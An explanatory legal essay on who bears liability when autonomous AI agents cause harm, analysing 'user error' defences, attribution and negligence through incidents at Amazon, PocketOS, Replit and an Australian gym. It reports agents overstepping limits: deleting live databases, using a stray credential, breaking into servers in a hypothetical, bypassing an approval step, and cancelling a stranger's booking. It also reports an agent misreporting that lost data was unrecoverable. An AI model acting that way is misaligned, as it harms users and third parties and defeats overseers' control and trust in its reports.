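# Liability for harms caused by autonomous AI agents, and how far "user error" explains them

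## Who is involved when an AI agent causes harm, and what is "user error"?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making purchases, with limited human direction. An agent may delete its owner's records, spend money on the wrong thing or enter a stranger's computer system, and liability law determines who bears the loss. Companies that make or use agents have often been the first to assign blame, saying that the person who set the agent up made a mistake. Amazon, for instance, attributed an outage involving its coding agent Kiro to user error. People use "user error" for several different claims, and a claim that helps a company against its own customer may be useless against an injured stranger.

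### How an agent acts and what it can reach

A chatbot produces text and leaves any action to a person. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as repeatedly planning, reasoning and using tools. The model processes the task and a record of what has happened so far, then selects a next step. Software around the model, called scaffolding, carries out that step, for example by opening a web page or querying a database. The result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or something stops it. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who asks an agent to book a holiday. The agent picks a destination, finds a room within the budget and pays for flights without the traveller specifying any of these steps.

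When an agent could take several actions and takes one that nobody specified, that selection is an agent choice. The term implies nothing about blame. Such choices can be hard to trace afterwards, particularly when one agent passes work to others. In an interview for *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a task that spreads across thousands of subagents until no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

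What an agent can damage depends largely on its permissions and credentials. A permission is a setting that allows it to read, change or delete particular data, or to use a particular service. A credential, such as a password or an access key, is what it uses to gain entry to another computer. An agent running under an employee's login can usually do whatever the employee can do with that login, including things unrelated to its task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with the cyber-security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, therefore advises never giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems.

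A permission differs from an instruction. If a user writes "ask me before you buy anything", the model will probably comply, but only its training leads it to do so. If the payment system requires the user's code for every purchase, the model cannot buy anything without it. Much of the argument over user error concerns people who relied on an instruction when they could have set a permission.

### The parties, in one example

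IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a hypothetical case involving all the main parties. Alice uses a personal assistant agent sold by Company Y. She gives it a link to a document, hosted by cloud company Z, that holds her name, telephone number and card details, with a payment limit. With every new task, she tells the agent to check with her before making purchases, opening sensitive data she has not authorised or taking any other high-impact action. One evening she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight, but Z's service is down for maintenance then. The agent breaks into Z's servers to get the document, prolonging the outage and accidentally making other customers' files public. Some of those customers then lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning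 shows it recognised that the break-in was a high-impact action requiring Alice's consent, but noted that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

| Party | In the example | What that party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the underlying model | Training, safety testing, how reliably the model follows instructions |
| Tool vendor | Company Y, and the maker of the browser software that clicks and types for the agent | The agent's tools, its default settings, its approval features |
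| Operator | Alice | Which data and accounts the agent can reach |
| User | Alice again | The wording of the task, and any watching while it runs |
| Third party | Z, and the customers whose files leaked | Z controls its own security; the customers control very little |

In a business, the operator and the user are often different people. One department sets the permissions, and an employee in another types the request. Some companies also fill more than one role, as when a model developer sells its own finished assistant. Z is hard to classify because it provides a service through which the agent works, as a tool vendor does, and has a storage contract with Alice. But it has no agreement with anyone about the agent, so it counts as a third party for the break-in.

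In a milder, real case reported by ABC News in August 2026, an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The agent also removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

### Why a person or a company must bear the loss

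An AI agent cannot be sued, because only a legal person, meaning a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises, can owe a duty or pay damages. A 2026 overview in Solicitors Journal found no court decision directly on liability for an AI agent, but it found that older cases consistently attribute a machine's actions to the person or company operating it. In the English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, for example, an automatic machine issued a ticket at a London car park, and the resulting contract was between the driver and the company that ran the car park.

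Legislatures could make some AI systems legal persons. New Zealand has done this for a river, and India recognises temples as legal persons. The Law Commission sets out the case for it, chiefly that victims would have a defendant where they might otherwise have none. But developers could use the agent to shield themselves from liability, and a judgment against the agent would be worthless unless it had money of its own. Some person or company would have to supply that money, so legal personhood seems only to move the problem.

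Sometimes no person or company is legally at fault, and whoever suffered the loss has to bear it. The Law Commission calls such cases "liability gaps" and points out that they are not unique to AI, because many ordinary accidents also leave nobody liable.

### What an injured person has to prove

Most claims between strangers depend on fault, usually negligence. To prove negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and so caused a loss of a foreseeable kind. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. Many countries impose it on the makers of defective products, although the claimant must still prove the defect and the damage it caused.

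Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Several people's conduct can each meet this test for the same event. A defendant may argue that an unconnected event broke the chain of causation, and the Law Commission expects some defendants to argue this about an AI system's unpredicted output. English courts relax the but-for test in limited circumstances. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), where several careless parties each contributed to a single harm, showing that one of them contributed materially may be enough to establish causation against that party.

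Foreseeability is the hardest requirement to apply to agents. The general rule is that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it came about need not be. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company might never have imagined the theft, but it could certainly have foreseen that a trading agent might lose people money. IMDA's working group could not settle whether the harm in Alice's case was foreseeable. Breaking into a server is arguably an abnormal escalation from booking a class. Some members answered that everyone now knows agents behave unexpectedly, so unexpected actions are themselves foreseeable. Unless someone first defines the kind of harm, that reasoning would make every loss foreseeable to everybody. Even if the harm is foreseeable, a defendant who took all reasonable precautions is not negligent.

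Comparative fault reduces a claimant's damages when the claimant was also careless. If a claimant loses £10,000 and the court finds them 30 per cent to blame, the defendant pays £7,000. English lawyers call this contributory negligence. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led panel under a senior judge, addressed it in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement of English law drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude AI from the rule, particularly where the injured person was using the AI commercially. It adds, in a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, that contributory negligence "can reduce but not extinguish liability for harm".

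### Two disputes under one phrase

Suppose the agent had also spent £2,000 of Alice's money on a course she never wanted, and she asks Company Y to refund it. Alice is now an operator claiming for her own loss. The starting point is her contract with Y, which makes users responsible for the agent's actions. "User error" is a real defence here because any carelessness by Alice counts against her. It would reduce her damages in a negligence claim, and a contract term might defeat her claim altogether, unless legislation on unfair terms stops Y from relying on that term.

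Z's claim is different because Z never accepted Y's terms, and a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it. Y's disclaimer might still matter, since IMDA's group thought it could affect whether Y owed anyone a duty of care. A court has no reason to treat Alice's mistake as contributory negligence by Z, which would require a failing of Z's own, such as weak security. If Alice was careless, Z can sue her as well. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports the Taskforce's view that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Y may still be liable alongside her if it was also careless, and legal systems vary in how much Z could then collect from each.

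A vendor that blames "user error" after its AI agent harms a third party implies that the third party should sue the user. But if the careless user is the vendor's own employee, the vendor may still be liable. Whittaker explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI system itself, because it is not a person who can commit a wrong, but an employer can be liable for an employee who used it wrongfully.

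### Four claims that "user error" can make

The simplest claim of user error is that the user gave a bad instruction. Whoever makes it must show that the wording invited the harmful act or failed to rule it out, that a reasonable person in the user's position would have worded the task better, and that better wording would have prevented the harm. For products sold to the general public, IMDA's group proposed the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". Alice probably meets it, because she told the agent to ask first. The last element may also fail in her case, because if the agent overrode her instruction, a better one might have made no difference. However, the evidence that it did so is the agent's written reasoning, which is not always a faithful account of what produced the action.

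A claim of excessive permission requires proof that the harmful action depended on access the operator had granted, that the task did not need this access, and that a narrower setting was available and would have blocked the action. It also matters who chose the setting. IMDA lists over-broad permissions among the errors of those who configure agents, but it also mentions OpenClaw, a personal assistant that has broad control over the user's device by default. An operator who leaves such a default in place shares responsibility for the misconfiguration with the vendor who chose it. The claim fails against Alice because the agent got into Z's servers without any permission from her. In the gym case, the claim would depend on how the agent made its changes. If the booking system let any customer's login alter another customer's place, the gym was itself at fault.

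Poor supervision means that somebody should have been watching or reviewing and was not. To establish this, one must identify when the person should have looked, and show that the problem was visible by then and that stepping in would have averted the harm. The Taskforce's example is a user who fails to intervene "when errors first emerged", which presupposes errors that a user could see. IMDA's group heard of a real case that is hard to call poor supervision. A coding agent had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way round the approval step. The company had arranged a review and nobody had neglected it. A critic can still argue that no one should have left the agent running unwatched, but that is a claim about the decision to start the run, and it is hard to sustain against someone who bought the product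 because it works unattended.

The last possibility is that the user went ahead against a warning. The user must have been warned of this sort of risk beforehand, and the harm must have come from disregarding the warning. Mishcon de Reya relays an example from the Taskforce in which a driver follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it has serious hazards another route would avoid. A court would probably reduce that driver's damages. Company Y's warning that the agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" identifies no hazard to avoid, so a user could heed it only by not using the product. IMDA's group, whose members included people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, worried that if such disclaimers were enough, every company in the chain would issue one and the burden would fall on end users. A warning this general may also hurt the company that gives it, because the company will struggle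 to argue that it could not have foreseen unexpected actions after warning users about them.

Instructions, permissions and warnings come before the agent starts, and only supervision happens while it runs. As agents work for longer stretches, fewer people review their individual actions, and an agent may make many choices between a mistake at the start and the harm. Which of the four claims still hold when nobody reviews those actions at all?

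## What did agents do in the disputed incidents, and who was blamed?

In four widely reported incidents of 2025 and 2026, agents took down a cost-tracking service at Amazon, deleted two live databases and removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Nobody reviewed the harmful step beforehand in the database and gym cases, and the Financial Times reported the same of the Amazon case. Amazon blamed its own staff's access settings, a founder who lost his data blamed two of his vendors, and the software company Replit blamed itself. In the gym case, the user said he never wanted anyone removed, and outsiders focused mostly on a flaw in the booking software.

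### Kiro at Amazon, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and sells by monthly subscription. Amazon's engineers also use it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, managers had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use and were tracking how quickly staff adopted it.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. Most of what is publicly known about what happened next comes from a February 2026 Financial Times report, based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. Citing that report, The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the agent chose to delete and recreate the "environment", meaning the servers, data stores and settings in which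 software runs. Engineers routinely do this with test systems, which no customers depend on. When it is done to a live system, customers lose the service until the rebuild is complete, and in this case the interruption lasted 13 hours.

The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. According to the newspaper, the engineers did not need a second person to approve the changes, although AWS normally required this.

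Amazon replied on its news site on 20 February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It traced the problem to a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. It also told the press that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

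Both accounts could be largely true, because a misconfigured role explains how the deletion was possible but not why it happened. Amazon said very little about the reason. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. If so, somebody either approved the deletion or had let the agent proceed without asking, and Amazon did not say which. Approving the deletion would be a failure of supervision, while letting the agent proceed without asking would be a decision about permissions, made before the agent had proposed anything. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the latter. But the employee, who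 called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", was talking about two of them together.

The Financial Times reported at least two outages, but Amazon disputes the second, which reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, another of its coding assistants. According to The Decoder, Amazon at first acknowledged a second incident but said it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". AWS also told The Decoder about safeguards introduced "following these events", in the plural. On its own site, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements could all be true if the second incident disrupted only an internal system, but then the denial covers less than a casual reader would suppose. Accounts of the Financial Times report also differ on timing, with The Standard placing both outages in December and others placing the second in "recent months".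 Because neither the tool's task nor any resulting loss is known, the second incident is weak evidence for either side.

After the December outage, AWS gave staff extra training and began requiring a second engineer to approve any access to production systems. These measures are in some tension with the claim of user error, as The Decoder argues, but companies also tighten controls after human mistakes, and a second reviewer would catch a bad command whoever had written it. The new rule does show that imposing the missing control across the organisation was up to Amazon, not the engineer. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that engineers should not generally be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

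Many developers skip review, as AWS did. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. In the survey, 96 per cent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it.

In this incident, Amazon made the tool, deployed it and employed the person who used it. Calling the incident "user error" therefore shifted the blame from a product Amazon sells to one of its own employees.

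Amazon cited "user error" again in March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site. Amazon said that only one of them involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the outage that involved the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that it had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the "user error" spread further than they should have. The phrase fits better here than it does for Kiro because a person took the last step, though the mistake began with the tool. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, adds that an internal Amazon document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, somebody removed that reference before the meeting at which staff were to discuss it. The removal may have corrected an error, but people inside Amazon had at first described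 the cause differently from the company's public statement.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, it had an agent working in its staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes before they reach customers. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, described the task as routine in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post on X the next day.

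When a credential did not match, the agent, which had no instructions for that situation, searched for another way in. It found an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses through Railway, the company that hosted its data. The agent used it to send Railway a single command that deleted a volume, or block of storage, containing the live production database. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept its ordinary backups of the volume inside the same volume, so PocketOS lost access to those too. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old.

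The damage extended beyond PocketOS to its customers, car rental businesses that had subscribed to its software but had not agreed to anything about a coding agent. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published the answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. Such an answer, like an agent's written reasoning, is weak evidence of what produced the action, and agents often apologise when a user is angry. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes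 another case, in which the agent blamed the loss on its "own carelessness". The command that the PocketOS agent sent to Railway is much better evidence, and Crane and Railway agree on its exact wording.

The rule, as the agent quoted it, prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and the deletion was a request to a hosting company, so the rule, read strictly, did not cover it. Most people would still understand the rule to prohibit other destructive actions too. But it was only an instruction, as Crane acknowledged when he wrote that such text is "advisory, not enforcing".

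Crane blamed two vendors. He argued that Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy a production environment, and that those guardrails had failed. He had paid for the most capable model and written explicit safety rules, so nobody could tell him that he should have bought something better. He did not say whether he had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands, which a defender of Cursor would want to know first. He thought Railway's failures were worse. Its system carried out an irreversible deletion without asking for confirmation, stored backups beside the data they were supposed to protect, and issued tokens that allowed any action in the account. He put off discussing the responsibility of Anthropic, the model's developer. He also said he had contacted lawyers.

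Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first answered on X that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". By the following Wednesday his emphasis had changed. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Cooper attributed the incident to a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions and called an old part of Railway's system that lacked the usual delay on deletions. Cooper assigned two of these causes, the agent and the token, to the customer, but the third, the missing delay, was Railway's.

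Abdelwahab, a colleague at Railway, was more forthcoming. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the programming interface too. Abdelwahab also conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice of access level obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work needed. Tom's Hardware read the post as an apparent admission of some fault.

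Railway and Crane still disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Any claim that PocketOS granted excessive permission depends on the answer. Crane wrote that every Railway token has complete power. Abdelwahab replied that "the right scope existed", and listed tokens restricted to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. The ordinary tokens on that list differ in how much of an account they reach, but the list doesn't show that any of them limits what the holder can do there. PocketOS wanted a token that could only manage web addresses. If those addresses belonged to the live system, a token for that environment alone might still have been able to delete the live database. Railway offered finer permissions through a separate login method, but designed that method for outside applications.

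Railway recovered the data that Sunday from disaster backups it stores elsewhere. Cooper said the recovery came 30 minutes after he spoke to Crane, and Crane publicly thanked him. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes a lasting three-month gap in the records, but this seems to describe the situation on Saturday, before the recovery, since Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. The Deep Dive also found that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement.

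Many onlookers blamed Crane. The headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("it's entirely this guy's fault"), quotes one such reaction. The critics have a case on two points that were within PocketOS's control. A powerful token was in a file that the agent could read, and the company had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane says he did not know how powerful the token was, which is a fair answer to the charge that he ignored a danger but a weaker one to the charge that he should have checked.

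### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was using Replit's agent to build an application. The application's live database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had announced a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything, and had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes without his permission.

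On about the ninth day the agent ran a command that wiped the records. When Lemkin questioned it, it wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty results from the database. This explanation is no more trustworthy than the one PocketOS received. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but Replit's restore function worked when he tried it. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

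Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He did not mention user error, and he offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. He also announced that Replit would automatically keep the development database separate from the live one, and that it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing any code.

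The changes Masad announced suggest why it would have been unconvincing to blame Lemkin for using an experimental tool on live data. Before those changes, the agent did development work on the same database that the finished application used. The product also had no switch for a code freeze, so Lemkin could ask the agent to stop making changes but had no way to force it to. Replit also sells to people with no training in software, who can hardly be expected to know that professionals use separate databases for development and for live applications.

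In a case from early 2026, by contrast, the user blamed himself. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when the automation began destroying the live site, including a database with years of course records. Nolan traces this to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that, by letting it both make and carry out the changes, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. Grigorev could have used Claude Code's settings that make it ask before acting. Lemkin had no such settings available, so the two men's different verdicts seem reasonable.

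### The gym waiting list, August 2026

The booking incident is the only one of the four in which the agent acted directly on a stranger. The user, Andrew Bird, is head of AI at Affinda, an Australian technology company, so he was not a novice. Men's Fitness reports that he had been experimenting with the personal assistant agent OpenClaw, connected to Anthropic's Claude, and asked it to book him into his gym's popular morning classes.

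The agent soon told Bird that it had found a way to book classes well beyond the gym's normal limit. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) puts this at several weeks past the limit, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts it at months. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tested this by cancelling the place of the first person on the list, so Bird was now third.

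The other customer lost a position in a queue and Bird gained one, but the agent did not secure him a place in the class, although some headlines said it had. When Bird asked the agent to reverse the change, it replied that it could not add the person back, and ACS reports that it cited the system's authorisation rules. The software apparently checked permission to add someone to the list but not to remove them. Bird then had the agent write a security report and alert the gym, according to Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. These details come largely from Bird and his agent's messages to him, so the technical explanation warrants some caution.

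Bird said that he had never intended to cancel anybody's place, and Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) likewise stresses that he had not asked for it. He had asked whether it was possible to move up the waiting list. A critic could answer that moving up always comes at somebody's expense, since a person in fourth place can reach the top only if three others fall behind or drop out. But the agent could have answered "no" or "yes, but only by removing someone". Instead, it tried it out on a real customer before reporting back, so Bird had no chance to refuse. However, Bird had just learned that the agent could get round the gym's booking limit, and he responded by asking for more.

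The Australian Signals Directorate did not name a culprit. It classed the removal as specification gaming, its term for an agent meeting an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user meant. It advised people who use agents to keep them to low-risk tasks and approve their actions, particularly where other people may be affected. It advised businesses that run online services to test their software for weaknesses and authenticate their users properly. Its advice placed less responsibility on the makers of OpenClaw and of the model, although either might have been able to build in a pause before the agent changed another person's booking.

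The table shows what people had arranged before each incident and what the agent then did. The entry for Kiro's choice relies on the Financial Times's sources.

| Incident | Human settings that made the harm possible | The agent's choice | Missing safeguard | Who controlled the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, December 2025 | A role with broader permissions than Amazon expected; engineers free to let the agent change a live system | Deleting and recreating the environment | A second person's approval for changes to production | Amazon |
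| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token with account-wide power in a file the agent could read; no recent backup outside Railway | Searching for another credential and deleting a volume to fix a mismatch | A delay on deletions through the programming interface | Railway |
| | | | A token limited to managing web addresses | Railway |
| | | | A block on destructive commands | Cursor, and PocketOS so far as it could change the settings |
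| | | | A recent independent backup | PocketOS |
| Replit, July 2025 | An agent at work on a live database, with a code freeze that existed only as an instruction | Running a command that wiped the records during the freeze | Separate development and live databases; a mode that blocks changes | Replit |
| Gym, August 2026 | An agent free to act on the booking system without Bird's approval of each step | Testing a cancellation on another customer | A check on who may cancel a reservation | The gym and its software supplier |
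| | | | Approval before any action that affects someone else | Bird, and the makers of OpenClaw |

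## When does an operator answer for what its agent did?

The user in the gym case said he never wanted anyone removed from the waiting list. Whether that helps him depends on the rules of attribution, under which courts treat one party's act as another's. Courts developed these rules for human representatives. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can commit the principal to contracts. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense because it is not a person. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise US case law, wrote in 2006 that computer programs are instruments of the people who use them, and that a malfunction nobody anticipated does not change this. On that view, a purchase made by an AI agent is the operator's purchase.

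### Contracts that no person reviewed

A human agent can bind a principal through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the principal has asked for, as the agent reasonably understands it. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. Suppose a shop privately tells its manager never to order more than £5,000 of stock, and she orders £8,000 worth. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit can usually hold the shop to the order, because shops normally let managers buy stock. The shop can still take the matter up with the manager.

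If an operator instructs an agent to "spend no more than £500" and it spends £800, the operator will probably have to pay unless the seller knew of the limit or had reason to suspect a mistake. The seller sees only an order from the operator's account with valid payment details.

US legislation reaches much the same result. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It broadly defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without an individual's review. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with a person or with another such program, in the latter case "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin cite Connecticut's version of this section in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), and argue that a principal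 cannot escape a contract by saying it did not know what its AI agent was doing.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound. In their official comments, UETA's drafters called an electronic agent a tool and thought that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also expected that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. A court could therefore distinguish today's agents from the ordering systems of 1999, but it would have little reason to, since the definition already covers programs that act without human review.

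Under section 10 of UETA, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10, can cancel the transaction if the program offered no chance to correct the mistake. The individual must also report the error promptly and keep no benefit from the transaction. But the mistake has to be the individual's own, so the section probably does not help someone whose AI agent ordered the wrong thing. That person would have to rely on the general law of mistake. Courts in common-law countries usually undo a contract for one party's mistake only if the other party knew of it or, in some places, should have known.

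It is hard to decide who knew what when programs act for both sides. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut off outside price data, and the exchange's software began closing other customers' positions at whatever price was available. It matched them with B2C2's standing offers to sell ether for 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

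The majority ruled for B2C2. Its program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges looked at what its programmer knew from when he wrote it until the trades took place. He had chosen the extreme price as a fail-safe for when market data ran out, and the trial judge found that he had not expected anyone to trade at it by mistake. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have recognised an obvious error. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades.

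The majority's approach is difficult to apply to an agent built on a language model because the same request can produce different actions, the developer's staff never considered the particular trade, and the operator may have written only a sentence or two. The trial judge expressly left open how the law should treat a computer that might be said to have a mind of its own. Mance's approach would be easier to use because it does not require finding out what the programmer was thinking. Both approaches concern when someone can get out of a contract, and both start from the rule that the program's trade commits the business using it.

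### Vicarious liability without an employee

Harm caused by an agent is harder to attribute to its operator than a contract the agent makes. An employer is vicariously liable when an employee commits a wrong in the course of the job, even if the employer chose and supervised that employee with care. Courts justify this partly because the employer profits from the work and is better able to pay or insure. But the doctrine requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and software cannot commit one, which is why the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce ruled the doctrine out for AI systems themselves.

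Several writers would apply the doctrine by analogy. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating the algorithms a company controls and benefits from much as courts treat its employees. Schneier, in a June 2026 essay on AI and liability, argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he writes, companies would have a reason to replace doctors, lawyers and writers with cheaper systems that also absolve them of responsibility for mistakes. Ayres and Balkin likewise think that substituting an AI agent for a human one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

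The analogy matters most for careful operators. If a delivery driver runs a red light, the employer pays no matter how well it trained the driver. Similarly, an operator who picked a well-tested agent, kept its permissions narrow and monitored it would have to pay if the agent did something that would be careless in a person. Under ordinary negligence, the same operator would probably owe nothing.

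Employers can avoid vicarious liability when an employee was acting on private business. That exception may seldom help an operator, because an agent that oversteps is often still pursuing the assigned task, as when Alice's agent broke into a server to get her card details. Deciding what counts as careless is a harder problem for the analogy with employment. Agents make some mistakes that no competent person would make and avoid others that people make daily, so the standard of a careful human assistant may be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

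### Judging the people behind a "risky agent"

Some wrongs require knowledge or purpose. If a program has neither, a business might avoid liability by having a program do the act. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume, where necessary, that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They also propose that where a human wrongdoer would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, courts ask instead whether those who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

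Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A language model that invents a criminal record has no such knowledge. Ayres and Balkin would therefore treat the model like a defectively designed product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing and filtering. The claimant would have less to prove than in a suit against a newspaper. They defend this difference on the ground that the stricter standard exists to keep people from being frightened out of speaking, and a program has no liberty to protect.

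They are less clear about an agent that misbehaves even though its operator took care. In one passage, they say people who use AI "should be responsible for the harms that occur" when its risks materialise, which resembles strict or vicarious liability. In another, they say that holding AI agents to an objective standard means holding the people and organisations that use them to a standard of reasonable care. A careful operator would be liable under the first passage but might not be under the second.

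Critics can also challenge the premise that agents lack intentions, which Ayres and Balkin limited to the agents of 2024. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in goals and formed strategies that nobody had given them. They propose factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. This could allow claims, such as fraud, that carelessness alone would not support. But Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI. The law firm Jones Walker explains that they separate a system's legal status from attribution, so a court could attribute its conduct to a developer, a business or a user without treating the system as a person. The two pairs disagree more about what kind of wrong occurred than about whether people should answer for it.

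A court also needs someone to whom it can attribute the act. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers all act through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. AI agents sometimes have no identifiable human in that role. Amazon and PocketOS were easy to find, but someone harmed by an agent running from an anonymous account may have nobody to sue.

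### Whether the misled person should have checked

Courts have begun to consider the argument that the person harmed by an agent made the error. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page on the airline's website where Air Canada stated that it did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on that page.

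British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care over its chatbot's accuracy, so the tribunal did not need to rely on vicarious liability. It described Air Canada as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

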